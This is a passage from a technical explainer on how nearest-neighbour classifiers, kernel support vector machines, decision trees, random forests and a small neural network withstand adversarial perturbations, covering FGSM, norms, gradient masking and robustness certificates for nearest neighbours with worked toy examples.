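# How nearest-neighbour classifiers, kernel support vector machines, decision trees and random forests withstand small input perturbations

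## The classifiers and the perturbations being compared

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, it might label a scanned digit as a number from 0 to 9, or a set of vibration readings as "healthy" or "faulty". An adversarial example is an input altered by a very small, carefully chosen change that makes an otherwise accurate classifier give the wrong answer. Most research on adversarial examples concerns neural networks, but older methods, still common for tables of measurements, are also vulnerable. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021) shifted motor-bearing data in the direction that hurt a neural network most. Almost all the decisions made by k-nearest neighbours and a kernel support vector machine stayed the same, while a decision tree, a random forest and another neural network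 lost accuracy. That difference could come from the classifiers or from the way they were tested. To tell which, we need to know how each classifier reaches a decision and what counts as a small change.

### Five ways to classify one point

Suppose an engineer has two sensor readings for each of six machines, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Three machines are healthy, with readings (0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4). Three are faulty, with readings (0.6, 0.6), (0.7, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.3). A seventh machine, which is healthy, reads (0.46, 0.30). Someone then raises both readings by 0.05, to (0.51, 0.35).

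The k-nearest-neighbour method has no real training stage. It stores the training data, finds the k stored points closest to a new input and takes a majority vote among their classes (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026, *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*). With k = 3, the seventh machine's neighbours are the three healthy machines. After the shift, the faulty machine at (0.6, 0.6) replaces one of them, and the vote narrows from 3–0 to 2–1, but the decision stays the same.

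A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. With a kernel, which is a function measuring how similar two inputs are, that boundary can curve. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, write the score of such a model as a weighted sum over the training points,

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

to which many versions add a constant. The Gaussian kernel is K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), where ‖x − z‖ is the straight-line distance and γ, the kernel width parameter, sets how fast a training point's influence fades. At γ = 10, a training point at distance 0.3 contributes 41% of its weight, and one at distance 0.6 less than 3%. If training penalises large weights heavily enough, all six machines end up with weights of the same size, positive for healthy and negative for faulty. Taking that size as 1 and the constant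 as 0, the seventh machine scores +1.41 before the shift and +0.84 after it. The score drops by 40%, but its sign, which determines the class, does not change.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. According to scikit-learn's manual page *Decision Trees*, the training algorithm picks at each node the feature and threshold that leave the classes least mixed. Gini impurity, a common measure of mixing, starts at 0.5 for the six machines. Splitting the first reading at 0.5, halfway between 0.4 and 0.6, reduces the impurity to 0, whereas the best split on the second reading reduces it only to 0.25. The tree therefore has a single test, whether the first reading is at most 0.5. The shift moves that reading from 0.46 to 0.51, which changes the result of the test.

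A random forest trains many trees, each on a random resample of the data, and combines their votes. Each split can use only a random subset of the features. For example, a forest might have three one-question trees. One again splits the first reading at 0.5. Another was trained on a sample that lacked the machine at (0.4, 0.4), so it splits the first reading at 0.45, halfway between 0.3 and 0.6. The third could use only the second reading, and its sample lacked the machine at (0.9, 0.3), so it splits the second reading at 0.5. The trees vote 2–1 that the seventh machine is healthy before the shift and 2–1 that it is faulty afterwards.

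A neural network passes the input through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and then applies a fixed nonlinear function. A network with one hidden unit is enough here, with weights set by hand to keep the arithmetic short. The hidden unit computes h = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the network's score is s = 3 − 10h, where a positive score means healthy. The network classifies all six training machines correctly. The seventh machine's score falls from +0.8 to −0.7.

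| Classifier | At (0.46, 0.30) | At (0.51, 0.35) | Equal rise in both readings that changes the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 nearest neighbours | healthy, 3–0 | healthy, 2–1 | just over 0.09 |
| Support vector machine, γ = 10 | healthy, +1.41 | healthy, +0.84 | about 0.12 |
| Decision tree | healthy | faulty | just over 0.04 |
| Random forest | healthy, 2–1 | faulty, 2–1 | just over 0.04 |
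| Neural network | healthy, +0.8 | faulty, −0.7 | about 0.027 |

This matches the pattern from the motor bearings only because of where the seventh machine lies. For a machine at (0.42, 0.60), raising the first reading by the same 0.05, to 0.47, changes the nearest-neighbour vote from 2–1 healthy to 2–1 faulty, while the tree still classifies the machine as healthy. The definitions of the five methods alone don't rank them by robustness, which depends on where the data lie relative to each boundary.

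### The gradient-sign perturbation

The rise of 0.05 in both readings was not arbitrary. It is what the best-known recipe for harmful changes produces when one applies it to the little network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the recipe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here x is the original input and y its correct class. L is the loss, which training minimizes and which grows as the model's output moves away from y. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each feature, how fast the loss rises as that feature increases, with the model's weights held fixed. An attack uses this gradient with respect to the input, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative, and 0 if it is zero.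 The perturbation budget, ε, is the distance each feature moves.

For the seventh machine, with the logistic loss L = log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient is about (6.2, 3.1). The loss is twice as sensitive to the first reading as to the second, but the sign function discards this difference, so both readings move by the full 0.05. The loss rises from 0.37 to 1.10.

The method ignores the sizes of the gradient's components and uses only their signs because, if the loss were linear in the input and no feature could move by more than ε, moving every feature by exactly ε in its harmful direction would do the most damage. This is exactly the worst case for logistic regression, whose score is a weighted sum of the features. Goodfellow and colleagues used the method on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For a nonlinear model,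 the method relies on a linear approximation around x, and an attack that takes many small steps can often find a more damaging perturbation.

By the same straight-line argument, tiny changes to many features can add up to a large change in a model's score. If the score is a weighted sum over n features and the weights have average size m, a gradient-sign perturbation that changes each feature by ε moves the score by εmn. For fixed ε and m, this movement grows in proportion to n, so it is 392 times as large for a 784-pixel image as for the two-sensor example. Zero-mean random noise of the same size moves the score far less, because its effects on individual features mostly cancel and their expected sum is zero.

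### Norms and the scale of the features

Comparing changes of different shapes requires a measure of length, or norm, and four norms are in common use. For a change δ with entries δ₁, …, δ_d, the table gives each norm and its value for two changes to the seventh machine. One is the gradient-sign perturbation. The other changes only the first reading, by 0.04, which brings that reading exactly to the tree's threshold.

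| Norm | Definition | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.04, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | number of features that change | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.071 | 0.04 |
| L∞ | largest change to any single feature | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Each norm favours a different kind of attack, as Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) describe in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. A limit on L0 favours changing a few features by any amount. A limit on L1 also favours changing few features, but it restricts the total size of the changes. A limit on L2 leads to smaller changes over more features. L∞ measures only the largest change to any feature, so an attacker may as well change all of them.

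The choice of norm can affect a comparison between models. To change the network's decision on the seventh machine, an attacker must make 2δ₁ + δ₂ exceed 0.08. The shortest such change has length 0.027 in L∞, 0.036 in L2 and 0.04 in L1. Changing the tree's decision requires a length of 0.04 in all three norms. The tree is therefore clearly harder to change than the network under L∞, but they tie under L1.

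A gradient-sign perturbation has L∞ length ε, but its L2 length depends on the number of features. If all d entries are +ε or −ε, the L2 length is ε√d. This is 0.17 for 12 features with ε = 0.05, and 2.8 for 784 pixels with ε = 0.1. The second perturbation is about sixteen times as long, although its ε is only twice as large. Clipping pixels to their permitted range shortens it somewhat. The L2 length matters for methods such as nearest neighbours that commonly measure L2 distance, because the input moves much further than ε suggests. However, distances between training points also tend to grow with the number of features.

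These numbers are meaningful only when the units are known. If the first sensor reported on a scale from 0 to 100, the tree's threshold would be 50 and the seventh machine would read 46. A budget of 0.05 would then be harmless to the tree, even though only the units had changed. Rescaling affects nearest neighbours and the Gaussian kernel more, because both add up squared differences across features, and a feature with a wide range would dominate the sum.

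Published budgets are therefore hard to compare directly. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. That is a quarter of the full range, but nearly every pixel is either ink or blank, and people can still read the digits. For colour photographs they used 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Meymani and Razavi-Far standardised malware features to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before applying budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, so their 0.25 is a quarter of a standard deviation. One example in Habibollahi Najaf Abadi's motor-bearing data has a root-mean-square value of −0.65. A raw root-mean-square cannot be negative, so the data must have been rescaled, but the paper does not specify how.

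A software default may not suit the scale of the data. The gradient-sign attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library of attacks and defences, uses ε = 0.3 by default, according to the library's *art.attacks.evasion* reference page. That is a severe perturbation for pixels scaled from 0 to 1 but a negligible one for blood pressure in millimetres of mercury.

### Models without a useful gradient

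The gradient-sign formula needs a loss that changes smoothly with the input, but nearest-neighbour votes and tree outputs change in jumps. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, describe how these classifiers divide the input space into regions with flat sides and give one constant answer inside each region. For a single nearest neighbour, the regions are Voronoi cells, each containing the inputs closer to one training point than to any other. For k neighbours, there is at most one region for every set of k training points, so the six machines give at most 20 regions when k = 3. A tree's regions are boxes, one per leaf. A forest's regions are the overlaps of its trees' boxes, and the three-tree forest above has six regions.

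Inside a region, a small step in any direction does not change the output, so the gradient is zero. At a border, the output jumps and there is no gradient. An attacker therefore cannot use the gradient to choose a direction. Using a tree's class probabilities instead of its predicted class does not help, because they are also constant within each leaf.

The support vector machine, by contrast, has a usable gradient, although *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) lists its linear support vector machine as non-differentiable. The predicted class label does change abruptly, as a neural network's does, but the score that determines the label has a gradient, and with a Gaussian kernel that score is smooth everywhere. The gradient-sign attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox accepts only models that supply a loss gradient. The toolbox's reference page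 *art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn* lists a function for computing one under support vector machines and logistic regression, but not under decision trees or random forests.

When a paper reports "FGSM on a random forest", the experimenter has therefore normally trained a surrogate (a differentiable model for the same task, usually a neural network), computed the perturbation on it, and fed the altered inputs to the forest without further changes. This is called a transferred attack, and it works to the extent that different models make mistakes on the same inputs, which they often do. The attacker can train the surrogate on data similar to the target's training data or, as Papernot and colleagues showed, on labels obtained by querying the target.

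A direct attack uses the tested model's structure, gradients or outputs. Against the one-question tree this is trivial, because the attacker can look up the threshold and move the first reading just past it, leaving the second unchanged. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has full access to the model and black-box if not. The distinction between transferred and direct attacks is more useful here, because "black-box" covers both transferred attacks and direct attacks that use queries.

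Another healthy machine in the toy example has readings (0.46, 0.05). For this input 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 is negative, so the network's hidden unit is off, the gradient is zero, and the gradient-sign formula returns the input unchanged. In a transferred test, the tree would appear to withstand a budget of 0.05, although raising one reading by just over 0.04 changes its decision. The network would pass a gradient-sign test at every budget, although raising both readings by just over 0.11 changes its decision. This is a small instance of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack or give it no useful information. So a successful transferred attack proves that a harmful change exists within the budget, but a failed one may reflect only a mismatch between surrogate and target.

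### Robust accuracy and the smallest perturbation

Robust accuracy is one of the two main forms in which experimenters report results. It is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It depends on both ordinary accuracy and resistance to perturbation, since an input that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure at every budget.

The smallest perturbation for an input is the length, in a stated norm, of the shortest change that alters the model's decision. Kantchelian and colleagues write it as an optimisation problem, minimising the distance between x and x′ subject to the classifier giving them different classes. Yang and colleagues call it the robustness radius. For the seventh machine, the radius in L∞ is 0.027 for the network, 0.04 for the tree and the forest, and 0.09 for three nearest neighbours. Some papers, including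 one by Yadav and colleagues, instead use the shortest change that makes the model's answer differ from the correct class. The two definitions agree on inputs that the model classifies correctly. For misclassified inputs the second definition gives zero, which can lower the average for a less accurate model.

Robust accuracy can be computed from smallest perturbations, but not the other way round. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plot the share of inputs whose smallest perturbation exceeds ε against ε. The curve's height at a given ε is the robust accuracy at that budget, and its height at ε = 0 is the ordinary accuracy. Two models' curves can cross. For example, one model might have smallest perturbations of 0.03, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.20 on four inputs, while another has 0.08 on all four. The first model's robust accuracy is 50% at both ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.10,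 while the second's falls from 100% to 0%.

Such reversals are common, at least among neural networks trained to resist attack. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε from the standard benchmark value, 17 defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, moved five or more places in the L2 ranking. All ten models on the larger ImageNet collection moved at least two places in the L∞ ranking. Forests could therefore be less robust than nearest neighbours at one budget but not at half or double that budget.

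Both measures also depend on the quality of the search. The size of any harmful change an attack finds is an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, which a better attack may find. Measured robust accuracy is likewise an upper limit on the true figure. For the small tree, the true value can be read from the threshold. For a forest of several hundred trees, or a support vector machine with thousands of training points in its sum, an attack that stops too early makes the model look more robust than it is. If the attack works better on one kind of classifier than another, the comparison is biased against the first.

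## Theory: when a nearest-neighbour decision cannot change

A nearest-neighbour classifier only compares distances, and a small perturbation can change a distance only slightly. We can therefore prove, for a given input, that no perturbation shorter than a certain length will change the decision. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. Distances and lengths below are L2 unless another norm is named.

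### A guarantee from two distances

With k = 1, let a be the stored point nearest to the input x, and b the nearest stored point of any other class. If x moves by δ, the triangle inequality says that its distance to a grows to at most ‖x − a‖ + ‖δ‖. By the same inequality, every stored point of another class stays at least ‖x − b‖ − ‖δ‖ away. So a remains closer than all of them as long as

2‖δ‖ < ‖x − b‖ − ‖x − a‖.

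A different stored point may become the nearest one, but it will have the same class as a. If the two distances are 0.4 and 1.0, no change shorter than 0.3 can alter the decision, regardless of its direction or how the attacker found it.

*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (Touza, 2026) proves a version of this guarantee for distances learned from data, which stretch some features more than others. The left side becomes 2κ‖δ‖, where κ limits how fast the learned distance can change as the input moves and is 1 for ordinary distance. With the settings in Touza's experiments, the formula for κ gives more than 1,000, so the guarantee covers only very small changes to the input.

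A Euclidean radius r guarantees the decision when each feature changes by at most r/√d, where d is the number of features. A radius of 0.3 therefore guarantees it only up to ε = 0.087 per feature with 12 features and ε = 0.011 with 784 pixels.

### The bisecting plane

The triangle inequality allows for the worst arrangement, in which x lies on the straight line between a and b. Usually there is more room. The point b becomes at least as close as a when ‖x + δ − b‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − a‖². Expanding both sides produces the term ‖δ‖² twice, and it cancels:

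δ · (b − a) ≥ (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / 2.

Dividing by ‖b − a‖ gives the distance from x to the plane that cuts the segment between a and b in half at right angles:

h = (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖b − a‖).

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) base their analysis on this quantity in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*. If a and b are at distances 0.4 and 1.0 from x, the numerator is 0.84, and h depends on their directions from x. If the directions are opposite, a and b are 1.4 apart and h is 0.3, the same as the certificate. If they are at right angles, a and b are 1.08 apart and h is 0.39. If they are the same, a and b are 0.6 apart and h is 0.7.

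The condition depends on the perturbation δ only through δ · (b − a), so only the component of δ along the line joining a and b matters. A perturbation perpendicular to this line, whatever its length, changes both squared distances by the same amount. For example, if a pixel is blank in every stored image, brightening it in a new image adds the same amount to every squared distance, so the decision stays the same for every k. The same change can alter a neural network's decision, because the network's weights on that pixel need not be zero.

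*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) describes a similar effect in images of 1s and 7s. Perturbations computed on a neural network spread over many pixels, including some that are dark in both digits, and brightening those pixels moves the image away from both classes.

The effect of a perturbation's direction depends on the number of features, d. If every feature changes by ε, with signs unrelated to b − a, the perturbation has length ε√d, but its component along b − a is typically only about ε. With 784 pixels, that is 1/28 of the length. An attacker who knows a and b can give each change the same sign as the corresponding entry of b − a, which can bring the component close to ε√d. Many perturbations computed for another model will therefore probably fail against nearest neighbours at values of ε where a perturbation aimed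 at the neighbours succeeds.

High dimension can also make a decision easier to change if the added features vary at random. Features that are constant across the training set do no harm. If we add random features to the right-angle case above that contribute 9 to the squared distance between each pair of points, the distances from x rise from 0.4 and 1.0 to 3.03 and 3.16, and the certificate falls from 0.3 to 0.07. The distance to the bisecting plane falls from 0.39 to 0.13, because a and b are now further apart while the numerator has not changed.

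Crossing one plane may not change the decision, since another stored point of the original class can still be nearer than b. To make b the nearest point, the input has to cross the planes between b and every stored point of the original class. The distance from x to the furthest of those planes is therefore a lower bound on the perturbation needed, and the smallest such bound over all choices of b is a certificate for x. The certificate can be smaller than the true radius when the closest location across all the planes is a corner where several of them meet. The gap was modest on handwritten digits, where Wang, Liu and colleagues report an average certificate of 1.37, against 1.49 for the exact smallest perturbation.

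### When several neighbours vote

Touza shows that the set of k nearest neighbours stays the same as long as 2‖δ‖ is less than the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th smallest distances. This condition is stricter than necessary to preserve the decision, because the majority class can stay the same when a neighbour is replaced. In the sensor example, the seventh machine's classification did not change when its vote narrowed from 3–0 to 2–1.

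Counting votes gives a better condition. With two classes and an odd k, a class needs m = (k + 1)/2 votes to win. Let p be the distance from x to the m-th nearest stored point of the predicted class, and q the distance to the m-th nearest stored point of the other class. If 2‖δ‖ < q − p, at least m points of the predicted class stay closer than the other class's m-th nearest point, so the predicted class keeps its majority. For the seventh machine with k = 3, p is 0.256 and q is 0.440, which gives a radius of 0.092. The shift of 0.05 in both readings has length 0.071, so this condition would have guaranteed in advance that the shift could not change the decision.

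Wang, Liu and colleagues sharpen the condition with bisecting planes. For each stored point of the other class, they measure the distance from x to the plane midway between that point and each stored point of the predicted class, and take the m-th largest distance. The certificate is the m-th smallest of these values.

| Guaranteed radius for the seventh machine | k = 1 | k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
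| Set of neighbours cannot change | 0.070 | 0.036 |
| Decision cannot change, by the triangle inequality | 0.107 | 0.092 |
| Decision cannot change, by bisecting planes | 0.170 | 0.101 |

Both figures in the last row are exact for this small data set. With k = 3, for example, raising the readings by 0.096 and 0.032, a change of length 0.101, moves the input to the boundary where the vote changes.

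Here the decision is easier to change with three neighbours than with one, because two of the three healthy machines are far from the seventh. On a larger dataset of images of 0s and 8s, the average certificate of Wang, Liu and colleagues falls slightly, from 2.27 at k = 1 to 2.18 at k = 9, while the average length of the harmful changes that their attack found rises from 2.49 to 3.79. The true average for each k lies between the two figures, so these results don't show whether extra neighbours make the classifier more robust.

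### Noisy labels and the number of neighbours

A certificate applies to one input and one training set. To draw more general conclusions about nearest neighbours, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri study how the radius changes as the number of training points, n, grows without limit. They consider two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and write η(x) for the probability that an input at x has label 1. If η(x) is 0.9, one in ten examples at x has label 0 on average.

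They prove that, for a fixed k, the radius at x shrinks to zero as n grows if the data have a density, η is continuous near x, and η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses many small, separate balls close to x. With enough data, each ball contains at least k training points, and by chance the k nearest neighbours of one ball's centre all have label 1 while those of another's all have label 0. The classifier therefore predicts both labels arbitrarily close to x.

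A little label noise can make a nearest-neighbour decision easy to change. If 10% of labels are wrong and k = 5, three or more of the five neighbours are wrong about 0.9% of the time. If an attacker can reach 500 separate neighbourhoods, the chance that at least one has a wrong majority is about 98.6%. More training data puts more neighbourhoods within the attacker's reach, which makes the decision easier to change. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this weakness. With the same 10% noise, the accuracy of a one-nearest-neighbour classifier still approaches 82%, where the best possible is 90%.

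Without label noise, however, a fixed k is enough. If η is exactly 0 or 1 throughout a region around x, the decision at x becomes robust as the data accumulate.

A sufficiently large k also works when labels are noisy. The paper proves that, for n training examples with d features, the robustness of nearest neighbours approaches that of the Bayes classifier, which always chooses the more probable label, if k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n). At this rate, every ball containing k training points has an average label close to its expected value, so label noise leaves no misleading regions for an attacker to exploit. The paper describes such a k as too large for practical use. If the theorem's unspecified constant is taken as 1, the formula gives 147 neighbours for 500 examples with 7 features, and nearly 23,000 for 60,000 images of 784 pixels. Accuracy alone requires only that k grows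 without limit while k/n goes to zero. Whether robustness needs the faster growth is an open question.

Matching the Bayes classifier also does not guarantee robustness. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, give an example in which the more probable label alternates so rapidly that an allowed perturbation can change the Bayes classifier's answer on any input. The Bayes classifier then has a robust accuracy of zero, while a classifier that always predicts the same label gets 50%.

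Because large values of k are impractical, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri propose cleaning the training set and then using a single neighbour:

1. For each training point, average the labels of its nearest 3 log(2n/c)/Δ² training points, where c is the accepted chance of failure. Assign a confident label only if the average differs from one half by more than Δ.
2. Keep the point if its own label matches its confident label and every training point within distance r has that same confident label.
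3. Add back as many of the remaining points as possible while keeping points with different labels more than r apart.

The theorem gives the cleaned rule a radius of at least r − 2τ in dense regions where one label clearly dominates. Here τ is a small distance, and some point kept in step 2 lies within τ of the input. The paper's supporting lemma derives this radius from the spacing between kept points with different labels, but that spacing seems too small to guarantee it. Two such points can be only 1.01r apart, which puts the boundary about r/2 from each. The triangle inequality gives a radius of r/2 − τ, which is a safer bound.

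The cleaning step needs a lot of data. In the paper's test on abalone, where the classifier had to sort shellfish by age from seven measurements, the settings imply averaging about 136 of 500 labels and requiring more than 95% agreement. Under attacks aimed at the neighbours, the cleaned rule still did better than plain one-neighbour classification at every attack size, both on abalone and on a synthetic two-dimensional data set. On images of 1s and 7s, with 2,000 examples in 784 dimensions, it did slightly worse against small attacks and better against large ones.

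### Classes with a gap between them

The negative result for fixed k depends on both labels occurring in the same place. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri study the opposite case, which they call r-separated distributions, where inputs of different classes always lie more than 2r apart. No input can be within r of both classes, so some classifier has perfect robust accuracy at radius r. (In the cleaning procedure above, r is the whole gap, not half of it.)

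Whether one nearest neighbour comes close to that classifier depends on how well the training data cover each class. Let t be the distance from a new input to the nearest stored point of its own class. All stored points of the other class are more than 2r away, so the certificate gives a radius of at least

r − t/2.

With r = 0.5 and t = 0.4, the radius is 0.3, as before. As training data accumulate, t shrinks and the radius approaches r. The paper proves the general result that, for r-separated data, robust accuracy at any radius below r approaches 100%, provided that k/n goes to zero. This holds even for k = 1. However, the same paper proves that histogram classifiers, which vote within fixed cells, can fail on such data.

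In the paper's simulation with two crescent-shaped classes and no noise, one-neighbour robust accuracy approached 100% as the training set grew. When noise was added, the fewest training points needed to restore the gap between the classes were first deleted, and robust accuracy levelled off at about 80%. Both results come from an optimal attack, so they don't depend on how well an attacker searched.

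The assumption is hard to confirm on real data, because the smallest distance between classes in a sample can only fall as examples are added. Among the six machines in the sensor example, the closest healthy and faulty pair are 0.28 apart, which would allow an r of up to 0.14. One more faulty machine at (0.45, 0.40) would reduce that limit to 0.025, and so would a healthy machine there mislabelled as faulty. Abalone probably has no gap at all, because the neural networks and kernel classifiers that Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri trained as surrogates were only 61% to 69% accurate, which the researchers attribute to noise in the data.

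### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The bound r − t/2 is useful only if t is small, and in 784 dimensions even a large training set leaves most of the space empty. But real inputs may occupy very little of that space. Images of a handwritten 1, for example, differ mainly in slant, thickness and position. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each class as a surface whose dimension m is much smaller than the number of features d.

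Their main theorem for nearest neighbours assumes that every unperturbed input lies exactly on the surface of its class, that the surfaces of different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the training labels are correct. It also assumes that no point on a surface is further than s from a training example of its class. An attacker may start from any point on a surface and move it by up to ε. The moved point is then at most ε + s from a training example of its own class and at least 2r − ε from any example of another. One-neighbour classification is therefore correct if

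s ≤ 2(r − ε).

This is the earlier bound applied to the worst-covered point on the surface instead of a single input. If the classes are 2 apart and ε is 0.5, the training examples may leave gaps of up to s = 1. The number of features doesn't appear in the condition, and the bisecting plane helps to explain why. If the surfaces are flat and parallel, there may be hundreds of directions that are perpendicular to all the training data and lead to neither class. Moving in any of these directions adds the same amount to every squared distance, so it doesn't help an attacker change which training example is nearest.

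The number of examples needed to cover the surface grows exponentially with its dimension m. For a flat sheet with sides of length 10 and s = 1, the paper's grid construction needs about 50 training examples if m = 2, about 175,000 if m = 5 and about a trillion if m = 10.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compare nearest neighbours with an idealised form of robust training that guarantees correct answers only within distance r of each training example. This requires s ≤ r − ε, half the spacing allowed for nearest neighbours. For two flat parallel sheets 2 apart with ε = 0.5, the exact limits on s are 1.41 for nearest neighbours and 0.87 for the idealised learner, which therefore needs about 135 times as many examples if the sheets are ten-dimensional. The idealised learner may answer arbitrarily beyond distance r of the training examples, but an actual network may still be correct there, so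 the comparison is between guarantees and doesn't predict how a trained network will perform.

The theorem still holds with some measurement error, but under a stricter condition. If training examples lie up to τ away from their surface, the condition becomes s ≤ 2(r − ε) − τ, so with r = 1, ε = 0.5 and τ = 0.2 the permitted spacing falls from 1 to 0.8. Wrong labels break the guarantee, because an attacker can push inputs towards even one mislabelled example on a surface. A random sample also tends to leave gaps in rare parts of a class, where an attacker can choose to start. Nobody knows r, s or m with any precision for real images, so even the paper's encouraging test on handwritten digits can't show that the theorem's condition held.

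### Optimal rates when classes overlap

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study classes with no gap between them. They assume that inputs fill a d-dimensional unit cube, with a density that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere, and that η varies smoothly and can cross one half inside the cube. Such data are neither r-separated nor confined to a low-dimensional surface, so the guarantees for those cases don't apply.

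The paper measures how much a classifier's error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error without an attack. The attacker knows the correct label and may move each input by an L2 distance of up to ε. This excess is at most the sum of two quantities and at least half that sum: the classifier's ordinary excess error, and the probability that an input lies within ε of a point where the classifier gives a different answer. An accurate classifier can therefore do badly under attack if its boundary is long and passes through regions with many inputs.

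How small can the excess be? The answer depends on the smoothness of η, written β, and on a margin exponent α, which is larger when fewer inputs have η close to one half. With β = 1, for example, η changes at most in proportion to distance. If η is equally smooth in every direction and αβ < 1, the best achievable excess for the least favourable distribution is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

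If αβ > 1, the second term is proportional to ε instead.

More data reduces the first term, but slowly in high dimensions. With β = 1 and α = 1/2, ten times as much data cuts it by 22% for 12 features and by 0.4% for 784. The second term doesn't depend on n, and remains even for a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution. It arises because η may cross one half many times over short distances, creating small regions where the more likely label differs from the one around them. A classifier can reproduce such a region, which exposes the inputs near its edges to attack, or ignore it and misclassify the inputs inside.

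The classifier that attains the optimal rate smooths over such islands by dividing the cube into cells and fitting a polynomial to the labels in each, with wider cells for larger ε. The extra smoothing can reduce ordinary accuracy. In the paper's one-dimensional example, with β = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = n^(−1/2), a classifier with the best ordinary rate has an excess under attack of order n^(−1/3), compared with an optimum of n^(−3/8). This difference is small in practice, a factor of about 1.8 at a million examples, ignoring constants.

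The paper doesn't prove that k-nearest neighbours attain the optimal rate under attack. The closest result is in Xing, Song and Cheng's *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation* (2020). They object that the earlier analysis by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri leaves out the area near the decision boundary, where mistakes are most likely. When they include it, they find that perturbations smaller than about n^(−2/(d+4)) leave the rate of k-nearest neighbours unchanged, while the excess error from larger ones grows with the square of their size. They say adversarial perturbations change only the constant.

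That conclusion holds for a weaker attacker. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the attack in that analysis is fixed in advance from the true η and does not depend on the classifier. It also does not depend on the example's label. Near the boundary both labels are almost equally likely, so pushing inputs across it corrects nearly as many errors as it creates. An attacker who sees the label moves only the inputs that the classifier gets right. Under comparable smoothness, the optimal worst-case excess grows in proportion to ε rather than ε². Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01 at ε = 0.1.

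Zhang and colleagues also tested two nearest-neighbour methods designed for robustness on 569 breast-tumour records, using three features rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Averaged over attack radii from 0 to 0.08, the error was 9.6% for the cleaned one-neighbour rule of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri and 8.9% for k-nearest neighbours on a training set pruned to leave a gap. It was 6.8% and 7.0% for two neural networks with robust training, and 6.4% for the new polynomial method. The nearest-neighbour methods had the highest errors at every radius, including zero, so part of their disadvantage was lower accuracy on unperturbed data.

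## Theory: how margin and kernel width limit changes in a support vector machine

A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel also compares a new input with stored training points, but it adds up their influence instead of counting votes. Its score therefore changes smoothly with the input, and we can bound how much a perturbation of a given length can change it. Distances and lengths in the input space are again L2 unless stated otherwise.

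### A flat boundary in another space

Let yᵢ be +1 or −1 according to the class of training point xᵢ. With the class written separately from the weight, the score is

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b.

Training chooses the constant b and the non-negative weights αᵢ. Points with αᵢ > 0 are called support vectors, and the others have no effect on the score.

A kernel is an inner product in another space. Some function Φ, the feature map, sends each input to a point in that space so that K(x, z) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(z)⟩. For the Gaussian kernel the space has infinitely many dimensions, but the computer only ever evaluates K. If w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢΦ(xᵢ), the score becomes ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ + b, so a boundary that curves among the inputs is flat in feature space. In the standard form given by Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, training minimises

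½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here ξᵢ is the amount by which a training point falls short of a score of 1 on its correct side, and C sets the penalty for falling short. The distance from Φ(x) to the flat boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, so a point with a score of 1 is 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. This distance is the margin, and a smaller ‖w‖ makes it wider.

The margin is not a distance between inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, the distance between two points in feature space is

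‖Φ(x) − Φ(z)‖ = √(2 − 2exp(−γ‖x − z‖²)),

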